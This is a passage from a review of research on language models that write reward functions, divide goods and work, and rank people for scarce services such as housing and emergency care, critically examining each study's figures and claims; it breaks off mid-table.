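Verma and colleagues simulated 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They took the mothers' characteristics and their behaviour without calls from ARMMAN's records, but made up the effects of the calls because the records contained too few calls to estimate them. They used 12 prompts, each a request to prioritise two groups, such as older mothers and those with little education, and ran each prompt on 15 versions of the problem.

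The results are percentage changes in listening compared with the usual objective. The first column is the sum of the two groups' changes, and the second is the change for whichever group did worse.

| Method | Sum of the two changes | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, single attempt | −0.9 | −7.3 |
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2 | −5.3 |
| Simulator scorer, utilitarian | 21.5 | 2.2 |
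| Simulator scorer, Nash welfare | 20.6 | 2.1 |
| Simulator scorer, maximin | 11.5 | 2.1 |
| Language-model scorer, utilitarian | 8.7 | −6.5 |
| Language-model scorer, maximin | 8.2 | −1.6 |

Under the Decision-Language Model, one of the two groups the operator had asked to favour typically ended up worse off than if the operator had stated no priorities. The simulator scorer avoided this on average, whichever welfare function it used. The language-model scorer was much less reliable. The paper describes it as better than all the earlier methods, but with the utilitarian rule the worse-served group lost more than under the Decision-Language Model.

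The sum was ten points lower under maximin than under the utilitarian rule, and the smaller change was no higher. This may be because the adjudicator's scores and the final evaluation measure slightly different things. The evaluation counted only mothers at the end of each scale, such as those in the lowest income bracket. When Verma and colleagues widened each group to two brackets, the smaller change was higher under maximin, at 0.3 compared with −1.2 under the utilitarian rule.

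With three brackets, every method left the two groups worse off in total than the usual objective did. The sum was −0.4 for the simulator scorer with maximin, −3.4 with the utilitarian rule and −8.7 for the Decision-Language Model. Verma and colleagues say the trends are very similar however they define the groups, and the simulator scorer does still score highest. But an operator who defines "low income" as the bottom three brackets would have done better not to state a priority.

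### Effects on groups that nobody mentioned

The budget is fixed, so giving more calls to a favoured group leaves fewer for everyone else. In one of Verma and colleagues' runs, the prompt was to prioritise low-income mothers, and the Decision-Language Model's reward reduced listening among highly educated mothers. Education was not in the prompt, but it is correlated with income.

Mistakes in the code can have the same effect. In one example from Verma and colleagues, the prompt asks for a focus on young mothers, but the language model's code rewards only feature 7, which the list it was given defines as having finished between six and nine years of school. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

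Their remedy is to add a clause for each feature that the operator left out, such as "do not change the utility distribution for education". The adjudicator scores this clause with the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how much utility would have to move between groups, and how far, to turn the new distribution back into the old one. They tested this with the simulator scorer and the utilitarian rule on the 12 double priorities and six single ones:

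| Method | Change for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model, asked to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model with extra clauses | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the benefit to the favoured groups. Scoring side effects separately cut the unintended shift by 69%. The favoured groups also seemed to gain slightly more, although adding goals when choosing from the same candidates shouldn't improve results on the first goal. Chance or scoring errors could explain this.

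The other side effect is waste when the operator favours people whom a call does little to help. Total listening fell by 6.2% under the Decision-Language Model and by 5.4% under the Social Choice Language Model. Adding a clause that asked for the highest total reduced the loss to 3.9%, but it also reduced the favoured groups' gain from 13.1% to 8.9%. With both kinds of clause, the loss was still 3.9% and the gain was 11.5%.

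These clauses protect only the features the charity records, and only one at a time. For example, calls could shift from educated to uneducated young mothers, and the same number from uneducated to educated older mothers, without changing the totals for age or education.

### Adding to the objective instead of replacing it

The Decision-Language Model writes an entirely new reward, with no guarantee that it preserves the total ARMMAN set out to maximise. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) keep the original reward and have a language model write a small bonus to add to it, a technique called *reward shaping*. The allocator receives the bonus whenever it calls a mother with the favoured characteristics. After each simulated run, the software compares the results with the previous run and describes the difference in words, for example that the total fell slightly while more of the calls reached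 the target group. It adds this feedback to the prompt, and the language model writes new bonuses.

For an allocator that uses the Whittle index, a bonus of 0.45 for calls adds exactly 0.45 to a mother's index, whereas a higher weight on listening multiplies the index. The bonus would bring Nisha level with Meena, but it would add the same amount for a mother whom a call wouldn't help at all. A higher weight would leave that mother's index at zero. Bonuses therefore make it easier to direct calls to a group, but also easier to waste calls on mothers they won't help.

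Xiong and Tambe tested the method on 800 simulated mothers with 400 calls a round, a far more generous budget than ARMMAN's. Low-income mothers made up half the population but received 22% of the calls under the original reward. When the operator favoured them, their share rose to 75%, above the 50% target in the prompt printed in the paper. The total fell under every preference tested, but it stayed steadier than under the Decision-Language Model, where it collapsed in one round. The paper doesn't report a test against the Social Choice Language Model, which can also include the original total as one of its goals.

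The paper includes a proof that VORTEX converges to a Pareto-efficient trade-off between the total and the operator's preference. The proof needs several conditions:

- The software finds the best possible policy for every set of bonuses.
- The measure of how far the calls depart from the operator's wishes is convex, and so is the combined problem.
- The language model's reading of the preference corresponds to some fixed weight between the two goals.
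- The written feedback points, on average, in the direction that would improve the weighted goal, and its errors have limited variance.
- The changes to the bonuses shrink from round to round at a suitable rate.

The first condition does not hold for large restless bandits, where the Whittle index is only an approximation. The fourth and fifth are harder to defend, because nothing in the method makes a language model take smaller steps over time, and the feedback can be misleading. In a log that Xiong and Tambe print, older mothers' share of the calls rises from 47.6% to 53.3%. The software reports that it has reached the target but still recommends a larger bonus. The language model returns the same bonuses as before, and the total changes again, presumably by chance.

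Even if all the conditions hold, the guarantee is weak. Ignoring the operator completely is also Pareto efficient, because it gives the highest total. The theorem doesn't determine how much of the total VORTEX will keep or how closely it will follow the operator's wishes.

### Who judges the result

*Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to working with a real operator. The team worked with Ethiopia's health ministry and public health institute on which rural health posts to upgrade, so that as many people as possible would be within two hours' walk of one. Instead of using a reward function, their method has a language model read experts' advice and move one or two facilities at a time between districts. An ordinary algorithm then picks the exact sites.

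Two settings between 0 and 1, a and b, limit how much coverage the plan can lose by following the advice. For a fraction a of the sites, the algorithm accepts a location in the recommended districts only if it adds at least b times as many people as the best location anywhere. The final plan then reaches at least 1 − e^(−ab) of the highest possible coverage. This is 63% when both settings are 1, and 39% when a is 0.5 and b is 1. Trabelsi and colleagues report that their plans always met this guarantee, but they say this about an experiment in which a was 0, so the guarantee was 0% and any plan would have met it.

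Gemini, not Ethiopian experts, wrote the advice, which consisted of 20 deliberately contradictory sentences in the role of four advisers. Gemini also wrote the function that scored how well each plan followed the advice. In all three regions, coverage fell as that score rose. Trabelsi and colleagues justify the loss by the extra knowledge that human experts contribute. That argument is fair for a real deployment but doesn't apply to invented advice.

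The rest of this research has the same gap. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write rewards for ARMMAN's problem, using 9,500 comparisons between candidates for 190 priorities. Because human judgments are expensive, another language model made the comparisons. Their training method discourages the model from being confident where the judge was undecided. When they reversed the judge's preferences 30% of the time, the rewards from their method beat those in the training data in 63.9% of comparisons, against 45.0% for standard training. With no reversals, their method won 35.3% of comparisons and standard training won 55.0%. There is no obvious reason for worse data to nearly double a method's success rate, so these figures may reflect the judge's behavior more than the quality of the rewards.

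Some of the trained models' rewards also favoured groups that the request didn't mention. Given the request "Prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries", the standard version added bonuses for low education and low income. The more cautious version dropped the income bonus but kept the education bonus.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a language model picks which of two options better fits the operator's description, and software builds a reward from many such choices. This generally matched the intended objective better than having the model write the reward directly, although it needed far more calls to the model. The descriptions again came from the researchers, who based them on rewards they already had.

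None of these studies reports a trial in which health workers or officials used the system for their own priorities. Such a trial would show whether people recognise their intentions in the result, and it would also include disagreements between them. Verma and colleagues suggest that their adjudicator could easily take prompts from several people. But a health worker who knew that the adjudicator added up scores could repeat her priority in different words to give it more weight. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists this kind of strategic feedback among the problems that still need systematic study.

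## Language models dividing goods and work among recipients

In the previous section's systems, a language model only writes the objective, and ordinary software chooses the recipients. An operator could instead have the model divide the resources itself. The welfare function would then come from the model's training, and nobody would have written it down. Researchers have tried to infer it from how models divide goods and work.

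### A mayor with twelve workers

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) prompt each of 20 language models to act as the mayor of a simulated town and assign tasks, one at a time, to 12 workers. Workers earn a commission for every task they are assigned, whether or not they complete it. The workers are also language models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The mayor receives only their names, such as AAA, and their scores on five standard tests. The tasks are mathematics problems and questions that require facts from several sources. If a worker fails, the mayor can reassign the task to another worker, up to a limit.

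The benchmark has 63 sequences of 50 tasks, each lasting about 100 rounds. Shi and colleagues built each sequence from tasks that the same workers tend to get right, so the strongest workers stay strongest throughout. The mayor therefore has to keep choosing between giving tasks to the workers who do them best and spreading the commissions around. The score rewards both:

score = (1 − G) × return on investment

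G is the Gini coefficient of the workers' task counts. Shi and colleagues call 1 − G fairness, and it would equal k/12 if k of the 12 workers shared all the tasks equally. Return on investment is the total reward for completed tasks divided by the total cost. A worker costs more if its answers are long or its model runs slowly.

For comparison, they also scored four simple rules:

- *Random* gives each task to any worker.
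- *Fairness* gives it to whoever has had the fewest tasks, and breaks ties by return.
- *Efficiency* gives it to one of the few workers with the highest return so far.
- *Hybrid* gives it to one of the six workers with the highest return so far.

| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency rule | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
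| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return of any model) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Random rule | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5 High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Hybrid rule | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

The scores aren't exactly the products of the other two columns, presumably because Shi and colleagues averaged them over the sequences. Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models, and the fairness and efficiency rules each beat all of them. The fairness rule beat Grok 4 on both measures. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on Arena, a leaderboard for general chat, but came 13th and 19th here.

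### Are the models utilitarian?

Shi and colleagues conclude from 20 models that most have a strong utilitarian orientation. They repeat the claim in the conference version, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), also from 20 models.

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of recipients' utilities, which in this town are the workers' commissions. The total commission hardly depends on who gets the tasks, and it rises when a worker fails, because the next worker earns a commission for the same task. Return on investment measures how productive the town is, not how well its workers do. The score resembles mean utility multiplied by 1 − G, a generalised Gini function, but it isn't one because its two factors measure different quantities.

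Shi and colleagues use "utilitarian" to mean that the models put productivity ahead of equality. The results don't support this very well either. Hunyuan-TurboS had the highest return of any model, but it was only 57% of the efficiency rule's return. The efficiency rule had a fairness score of 0.250, equivalent to three workers sharing all the tasks. The models scored between 0.415 and 0.637, equivalent to five to eight workers. An allocator that mainly prioritized productivity would have concentrated the tasks much more.

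The inequality the models created raised their returns only slightly. The five least equal models had an average return of 53.1, compared with 46.4 for the five most equal. GPT-5 High was the least equal but had a lower return than DeepSeek-V3. The best of the models got about twice the return of the hybrid rule with similar inequality, which suggests the models weren't choosing at random, but they still missed most of the available efficiency.

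The prompt may explain the middling shares. Its instruction to the mayor is to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", with no weights for the two goals and no formula for the score. Dividing most of the tasks among half a dozen workers is a reasonable way to follow that instruction. The paper reports no run in which return was the mayor's only goal, so its results cannot show whether a model that fell short of 122 chose not to concentrate the work or failed to find the right workers.

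### Why the returns were low

Limited memory is one possible cause. Shi and colleagues kept only the three most recent turns to shorten the input, so by the middle of a sequence the mayor had lost nearly all of its earlier reasoning. However, the feedback after each assignment includes a table of every worker's task count, success rate, cost and return so far, and the simple rules need only the counts and returns. The short memory may have made the models less consistent, but it doesn't explain why they did worse than rules that use figures that were also in the models' input. A run with the full history would show how much the short memory mattered.

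Reliance on reputation looks like a better explanation. The workers' initial test scores stay in the prompt throughout. The correlation between a worker's test scores and the number of tasks it received was between 0.56 and 0.64 among the five highest-scoring mayors, and between 0.67 and 0.88 among the five lowest. Grok 4 was the extreme case, with a correlation of 0.88 for test scores and only 0.26 for actual returns. Test scores are a poor guide here because they ignore cost, and a large model that answers well can be expensive to run. The prompt mentions information about each worker's cost, but the table that follows has no column for it.

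The feedback may also have been faulty. In the example that Shi and colleagues print, worker DDD has completed one of two tasks, but the table shows no reward for DDD and a return of zero. The overall return in the same message, 11.73, is correct only if DDD's success counts. A mayor who trusted the table would have wrongly concluded that DDD was not useful. If the same error occurred during the experiment, the models had worse information than the summary suggests.

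### Shorter answers and pressure to be fair

Shi and colleagues also limited how much nine of the models could write before choosing a worker. They report that models became more utilitarian as they reasoned less, with less equality and higher returns. Averaging their figures over the nine models gives a different picture:

| Measure | No limit | Brief reasons | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
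| Average return | 55.1 | 57.0 | 54.3 |
| Models with a higher Gini than without a limit | | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Models with a higher return than without a limit | | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Shares became more unequal, but the average return barely changed, and it was slightly lower under the strictest limit than with no limit. Hunyuan-TurboS's Gini coefficient rose from 0.55 to 0.74 while its return fell from 69 to 47. Giving more work to fewer people without getting more done is poor allocation, whatever one's view of utilitarianism. One of the nine models, o3, wrote as much under the one-sentence limit as without it, so its result provides little evidence about the effect of shorter reasoning. The abstract of the 2026 version still mentions the effect of persuasion but not that of output length.

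In the persuasion experiment, Shi and colleagues added a few sentences about fairness to the prompt. They tried four versions on the five best and five worst models. The table shows the average changes.

| Addition to the prompt | Fairness | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness will strengthen your position as mayor | +0.08 | −7.28 | +1.38 |
| You risk dismissal if you are unfair | +0.08 | −6.26 | +1.52 |
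| Fairness is a principle of justice | +0.03 | −2.69 | +0.63 |
| Fairness is a value the team shares | +0.02 | −1.03 | +0.48 |

The last two rows may be swapped, because the paper's definitions of these conditions don't match the prompts printed for them, but their effects are similar. Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to rewards and penalties than to moral arguments. But the first two prompts also contain a direct order, "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member", and the other two don't, so the models may have just followed the order. Testing that sentence without a promise or threat would separate the two explanations.

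Some models changed a lot. Under the threat, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and its return fell from 72 to 53. The reported fairness of 0.393 for DeepSeek-V3.1 when promised a stronger position, an apparent drop, is probably its Gini coefficient, because its score of 31.43 on a return of 52.85 implies a fairness of about 0.59. The highest score under any of the four prompts was DeepSeek-V3's 34.73, which is below the score of the rule that picks whoever has had the fewest tasks.

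An operator can shift the balance towards equality by adding a sentence to the prompt, but anyone else who can add one can also shift the balance.

### Dividing goods by people's stated values

The utilitarian claim is easier to test when recipients have stated how much they value each good, because the sum of their utilities is then well defined. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods "fairly". They compared the results with those of Spliddit's algorithm, which maximises Nash welfare. They used 4,835 real divisions from Spliddit and artificial cases with two to ten people and up to five goods per person. The standard artificial case had five people and 15 goods.

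The table shows how close the average division came to meeting each criterion, with 100% meaning that it met the criterion in full.

| Criterion | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Maximum Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) | 35% | 36% | 17% | 100% |
| Envy-freeness | 13% | 15% | 8% | 67% |
| Proportionality | 20% | 22% | 12% | 81% |
| Maximin share | 33% | 35% | 18% | 99% |
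| Highest possible sum of utilities | 92% | 94% | 94% | 86% |

An EF1 figure of 35% means that the person with the most cause for envy valued her own share at about a third of someone else's, even with one of that person's goods left out. The models' totals were six to eight percentage points closer to the maximum than the algorithm's, but few people who asked for a fair division would accept that much envy in exchange for a higher total.

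The gap grew when some people's values had larger totals than others', up to nine times larger in the most extreme setting. In that setting, the algorithm accepted a much lower sum to keep the division EF1, while the models kept the sum high and satisfied EF1 much less often. As with the clinic that scored its patients out of 100, using raw numbers favors whoever reports larger ones.

These results fit the utilitarian description much better than the town's do, but not perfectly. With additive values, an allocator can reach the highest sum by giving each good to whoever values it most, and the models fell 6% to 8% short of that sum. When there were as many goods as people, they also tended to give each person one good, even if this lowered the total.

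Cookson and colleagues ask whether the models missed the highest sum because they favored fairness or because they couldn't find it. They tried listing everybody's values for each good on one line, instead of listing each person's values together. The problem stayed mathematically the same, but the new layout raised the total for Claude and Gemini, probably because it made the highest value for each good easier to spot. This means that part of the shortfall came from difficulty finding the highest sum.

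The prompt could also explain the unfairness, because it told the models to return only the list of who gets what, with no reasoning. A model can maximise the sum by looking at each good separately, but to avoid envy it has to keep track of what everyone has received so far, which is much harder without reasoning along the way. The town's mayors also produced more unequal shares when they had less room to write. An operator who wants a fair division should at least let the model reason first, or have it call an algorithm.

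The models divided goods in much the same way whether the prompt described siblings sharing heirlooms, company teams sharing machines, or unnamed people sharing objects. Changing the goal had a larger effect. When Cookson and colleagues defined EF1 and asked for it by name, the models came closer to it on average, but they still did worse as people's totals diverged. When the prompt presented EF1 as a pure mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or sharing goods, GPT-4o and Gemini no longer did worse as totals diverged, but Claude still favoured the total. Cookson and colleagues therefore recommend giving a model the mathematical objective and leaving out the word "fair", which seems to introduce other ideas about how to divide the goods.

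All three models were fairer on the real Spliddit cases than on the artificial ones, even when everyone's values in the artificial cases had the same total. More than 99% of the real cases had at most five people and 15 goods.

### Making a fair division and recognising one

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compares models with people on ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. Each problem has a few recipients and three to six goods. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered every problem 100 times. The models could leave goods undistributed, which sharpens the conflict between criteria.

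In Hosseini and Khanna's introductory example, one person values goods A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Utilities | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 45, 40 | Envy-free |
| C | A | 35, 35 | Equitable |
| A | B and C | 45, 65 | Maximin |
| A and C | B | 80, 40 | Highest sum |

No division of all three goods is envy-free here, so avoiding envy requires throwing something away. The equitable division discards good B and makes the two people exactly equal, but leaves both worse off than in the first row.

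People often favoured this kind of equality, but the models almost never did unless the division was also envy-free. When the two criteria conflicted, the models frequently chose an envy-free division despite large gaps in utility. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave envy-free answers 51.1% of the time, compared with 43.8% for people. It usually gave each person one highly valued good and, if necessary, discarded the rest. With more goods to divide, every model except GPT-4o often produced divisions that met no recognised criterion or that people rarely proposed.

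This looks like the opposite of what Cookson and colleagues found, although both studies tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Problem size probably explains much of the difference. With three goods, a model can avoid envy by giving each person something they like and throwing the rest away. Cookson and colleagues' standard case had 15 goods, and the models had to hand out all of them.

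Three of Hosseini and Khanna's problems included money, so a person who got the less valuable good could be given more cash to make up for it. People often used money this way, but GPT-4o was the only model that did. When the prompt didn't ask for fairness, all the models went for the highest total value across recipients.

The models' answers changed most when they were given a menu of finished divisions. Asked to pick the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the equitable one, although they almost never produced such a division themselves. At least for these two models, the failure to equalise utilities did not reflect a settled preference for something else. Recognising an equitable division only requires comparing a few numbers, which is easier than searching through many combinations to construct one. An operator could generate the candidates with ordinary software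 and let the model choose. The Social Choice Language Model reverses these roles.

Other changes to the prompt worked less well. Telling a model that it cared about a particular kind of fairness didn't make it apply that kind reliably, although GPT-4o was more consistent than the other models. Making the model one of the recipients changed which divisions it treated as fair, whereas people's answers did not change significantly when Herreiner and Puppe made them recipients.

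### Telling preferences from ability

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, designed a test that includes the kind of check missing from the simulated town. They call it a *litmus test*. An agent repeatedly assigns tasks to workers in a setting where efficiency and equality conflict, and it gets three scores:

- The *litmus score* measures how it trades one goal against the other.
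- The *reliability score* measures how consistent its choices are, so that noise doesn't pass for a preference.
- The *competency score* measures how well it does in the same or a very similar setting when it has only one clear goal.

If a model can't maximise efficiency when that is its only task, its failure to do so in the main test doesn't show that it values equality.

Fish and colleagues tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The newer models generally scored higher for both competency and reliability, so their choices are better evidence of a stable tendency. Models that favoured equality also showed more bias towards the US Democratic Party in two separate evaluations of political bias. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that litmus scores carry over to other domains. If they do, an operator who chooses a model because it favours equality could also get a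 model with political leanings. Fish and colleagues also tried 36 variations of the prompt on a different litmus test, which measures patience, and found that they made little difference there.

In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's welfare function from a series of choices between two outcomes. They assume this function is a power mean, a type of average that ranks outcomes the same way as the alpha-fair family. A single number, α, then sets where the function falls between the sum and maximin.

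Suppose a model must give two people utilities of either 9 and 1 or 4 and 4. The two options tie when α is ½, since √9 + √1 = √4 + √4, so a model that picks 4 and 4 has an α above ½. The next options could be 9 and 1 or 3 and 3, which tie under Nash welfare, where α is 1. If each question halves the remaining range of α, ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Becquey and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the search space, and report informative differences between models.

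This method requires very little calculation, so a model's limited ability should distort the answer less. But it resembles Hosseini and Khanna's menu, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose divisions they almost never produced unprompted. The α inferred from a model's choices may therefore differ from the one it applies when it builds an allocation itself.

### Judging one's own share

Only one of these comparisons, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), includes a model from 2026, and it tests how the model judges its own share as a recipient, not how it allocates. Four pirates divide ten pieces of treasure, and each pirate values each piece at between $1 and $50. The model, as one of the pirates, sees its own share and, in most versions, everyone else's. It then says whether its share is acceptable or, in other versions, whether it would like to swap with another pirate.

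Han and colleagues used answers from 150 people, each of whom answered ten such questions. For each person, they ran each model once on the same questions in the same order. The models' answers matched that person's answers between 55% and 67% of the time.

| Measure | People | Phi-4 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the matched person | | 67% | 55% | 60% | 61% |
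| Agreement with the most common human answer | | 82% | 60% | 69% | 68% |
| Found the share acceptable | 73% | 63% | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| Declined to swap | 31% | 26% | 46% | 26% | 26% |

GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, agreed with people less often than the far smaller Phi-4. Agreement between models and people was highest for shares that were obviously too small or very large, where people also agreed with one another. It was lowest for the cases in between, where an operator would most want advice.

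The models ranked the fairness criteria in much the same order as people did. But people accepted a share that met only a weaker guarantee, such as EF1 or the maximin share, about half the time, while most models did so far less often and the advanced reasoning models almost never did. Most models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did. Seeing everyone's treasure, rather than only their own, raised people's acceptance of shares that met one of three standard criteria from 80% to 86%, but lowered GPT-5.6-Terra's from 33% to 19%.

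Han and colleagues point out that a stricter fairness standard isn't safer, because indivisible goods often can't be divided exactly fairly. An agent negotiating for a recipient could insist on an envy-free share and reject an offer the recipient would have been happy with.

People made less than half of the swaps that would have benefited both pirates or at least harmed neither, while every model made more than 80% of them. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. The models' tendency to make mutually beneficial swaps would be useful in an allocator. The absence of self-sacrificing swaps matters less there, because an allocator has no share of its own.

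The wording of the question largely determined which criterion a model applied. Han and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and a smaller DeepSeek model. When these models saw only their own share and were asked whether it was acceptable, 75% to 100% of their answers relied on proportionality. When they were asked whether to swap, 65% to 97% of their answers considered only their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. Changing the pirates to siblings or refugees, or the treasure to disaster relief, made little consistent difference. An operator may therefore change the standard a model applies unintentionally by asking "is this acceptable?" rather than "would anyone want to trade?"

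The study's participants were mostly from the United States and Canada, and the scenarios left out need, merit and past disadvantage. Even for this narrow group, training models on the human answers didn't fix the mismatch. Phi-4 improved on some questions by learning to give the most common answer, regardless of the share. Gemma 3, another small model, lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the questions about swapping. A model that always gives the majority's answer misrepresents everyone who disagrees, which could be nearly half the people it stands in for on the contested questions.

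## Language models ranking people for scarce services

Housing places and emergency doctors can't be split among everyone who needs them. A homeless family either gets a place or waits, so agencies rank people and serve the highest-ranked first. Caseworkers and triage nurses usually do this ranking with the help of standard questionnaires. Researchers have begun to test whether language models could do it instead.

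Asking a model to rank a long list in one go works badly, because the result depends on the length of the list and the order of the names. The usual alternative is *pairwise ranking*, which has four steps:

1. Describe each person in text, for example with their answers to an intake questionnaire or their pulse and blood pressure.
2. Show the model two people at a time and ask which should come first.
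3. Combine the answers into one ranking. The simplest way is to count how many comparisons each person wins.
4. Serve people from the top until the budget, K, runs out.

The operator's objective affects the ranking only through the question asked in step 2. Asking "Who is more vulnerable?" can put two households in the opposite order from asking "Who would gain more from a place?", just as ranking by need and ranking by benefit gave opposite orders for Nisha and Meena.

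The number of pairs also grows quickly. Among 500 people there are 124,750, so researchers usually ask about only some of them.

### Contradictions within one run

Suppose Gail, Hugo, Iris and Jon are waiting for one shelter bed. In pairwise comparisons, the model puts Gail ahead of Hugo, Hugo ahead of Iris, Iris ahead of Gail, and all three ahead of Jon. Gail, Hugo and Iris each win two comparisons and Jon wins none, so the results establish only that Jon comes last. Whoever gets the bed, at least one person the model put ahead of them will still be waiting.

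Three answers that form a loop like this are a *circular triad*. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a measure from 1940 that counts these loops to test how far a judge's answers fit together. If person i wins sᵢ comparisons out of n − 1, the number of circular triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The first term counts every group of three. The second counts the groups in which one person beats both others, which can't contain a loop. For the four people above, T = 4 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1.

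The *coefficient of consistency*, ζ (zeta), compares T with the largest number of loops possible:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even

A ζ of 1 means there are no loops. Four people can have at most two loops, and this group has one, so ζ is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If a fifth person joins the queue and loses to everybody, there is still only one loop, but the maximum is five, so ζ rises to 0.8. Scores from very small groups of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

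For large groups, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of groups of three that form a loop. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would create loops in about a quarter of the groups of three and score about 0. A score of 0.8 means that r is about 5%.

### Agreement between two runs

An operator can also run the whole procedure twice and compare the rankings. *Kendall's tau* (τ) does this by counting pairs:

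τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the first run gives Gail, Hugo, Iris, Jon and the second gives Gail, Iris, Hugo, Jon, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model picks a random order before each run and answers every question from it, its answers within a run are always consistent, so ζ is 1. But its rankings from different runs are unrelated, and the model is running an undisclosed lottery. If another model repeats the loop of Gail, Hugo and Iris every time, and software breaks ties alphabetically, its rankings are identical and τ is 1, although ζ is only 0.5. Gail then gets the bed because of her name.

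The two measures also respond differently to extra data. Pokharel and colleagues simulated a judge ranking 30 people, with a ζ of about 0.86. When each run used a random 20% of the judge's answers, τ between runs was about 0.55. When both runs used all the answers, τ rose to 1, while the average estimate of ζ stayed the same. An operator who finds a high ζ but a low τ should therefore ask about more pairs. More questions won't remove the contradictions if ζ is low. Pokharel and colleagues suggest checking ζ on a small group before running a full ranking. They used 30 people, which takes 435 comparisons.

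### Three models on housing and emergency care

Pokharel and colleagues had language models rank people using two sets of real records. One set contained questionnaires that people seeking homeless services in St. Louis answered between 2021 and 2024, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The other contained the arrival records of 500 emergency patients at a Boston hospital, with their vital signs, complaints and medications. Because the records were sensitive, the researchers used three small models that could run on their own machines. Each model ranked each group twice, using a random 40% of the pairs each time.

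| Group | Llama 3 8B, ζ and τ | DeepSeek-R1 8B, ζ and τ | Qwen2.5 7B, ζ and τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.93 |
| Young people | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.92 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.90 |

Llama contradicted itself least in every group. Pokharel and colleagues rank Qwen first for agreement between runs (τ) in every group, including single adults, and conclude that an operator using only one of these measures would pick a different model depending on which one they used. Qwen's lead in τ is clear for families but only about 0.001 for young people and emergency patients, and each τ comes from a single pair of runs.

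Even a τ of 0.90 means one pair in twenty changes order between runs. For 500 patients, that is more than 6,000 pairs. The swaps matter most around place K, where they can change who is served.

Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of loops stayed roughly constant as group size increased, whereas a standard model of noisy choices predicts that it would shrink. They take this as evidence that the language models' errors are not concentrated among people of similar rank. But they drew the smaller groups at random from the full set, and such samples have the same share of loops on average as the full set, whatever causes the loops. The result supports using a small sample to estimate ζ.

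A model would occasionally name one household and then give reasons for choosing the other, so the researchers used a second model to extract the decision from each response. In the housing task, the second model had to identify which household was "selected for Transitional Housing", although the first model had been asked only which was more vulnerable.

Neither ζ nor τ measures whether a ranking is right. A judge that ranked everybody by surname would score 1 on both. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can't detect a consistently biased judge.

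### The same households a year earlier

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) had already compared language models' rankings of the same St. Louis households with official scores and with what caseworkers did. The rankings came from Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, again with 40% of the pairs. The official scores come from the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that more than a thousand North American communities have used to assess how vulnerable a homeless household is.

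The table uses Spearman's ρ, another measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Where there are two figures, they are for the model's two runs.

| Comparison | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
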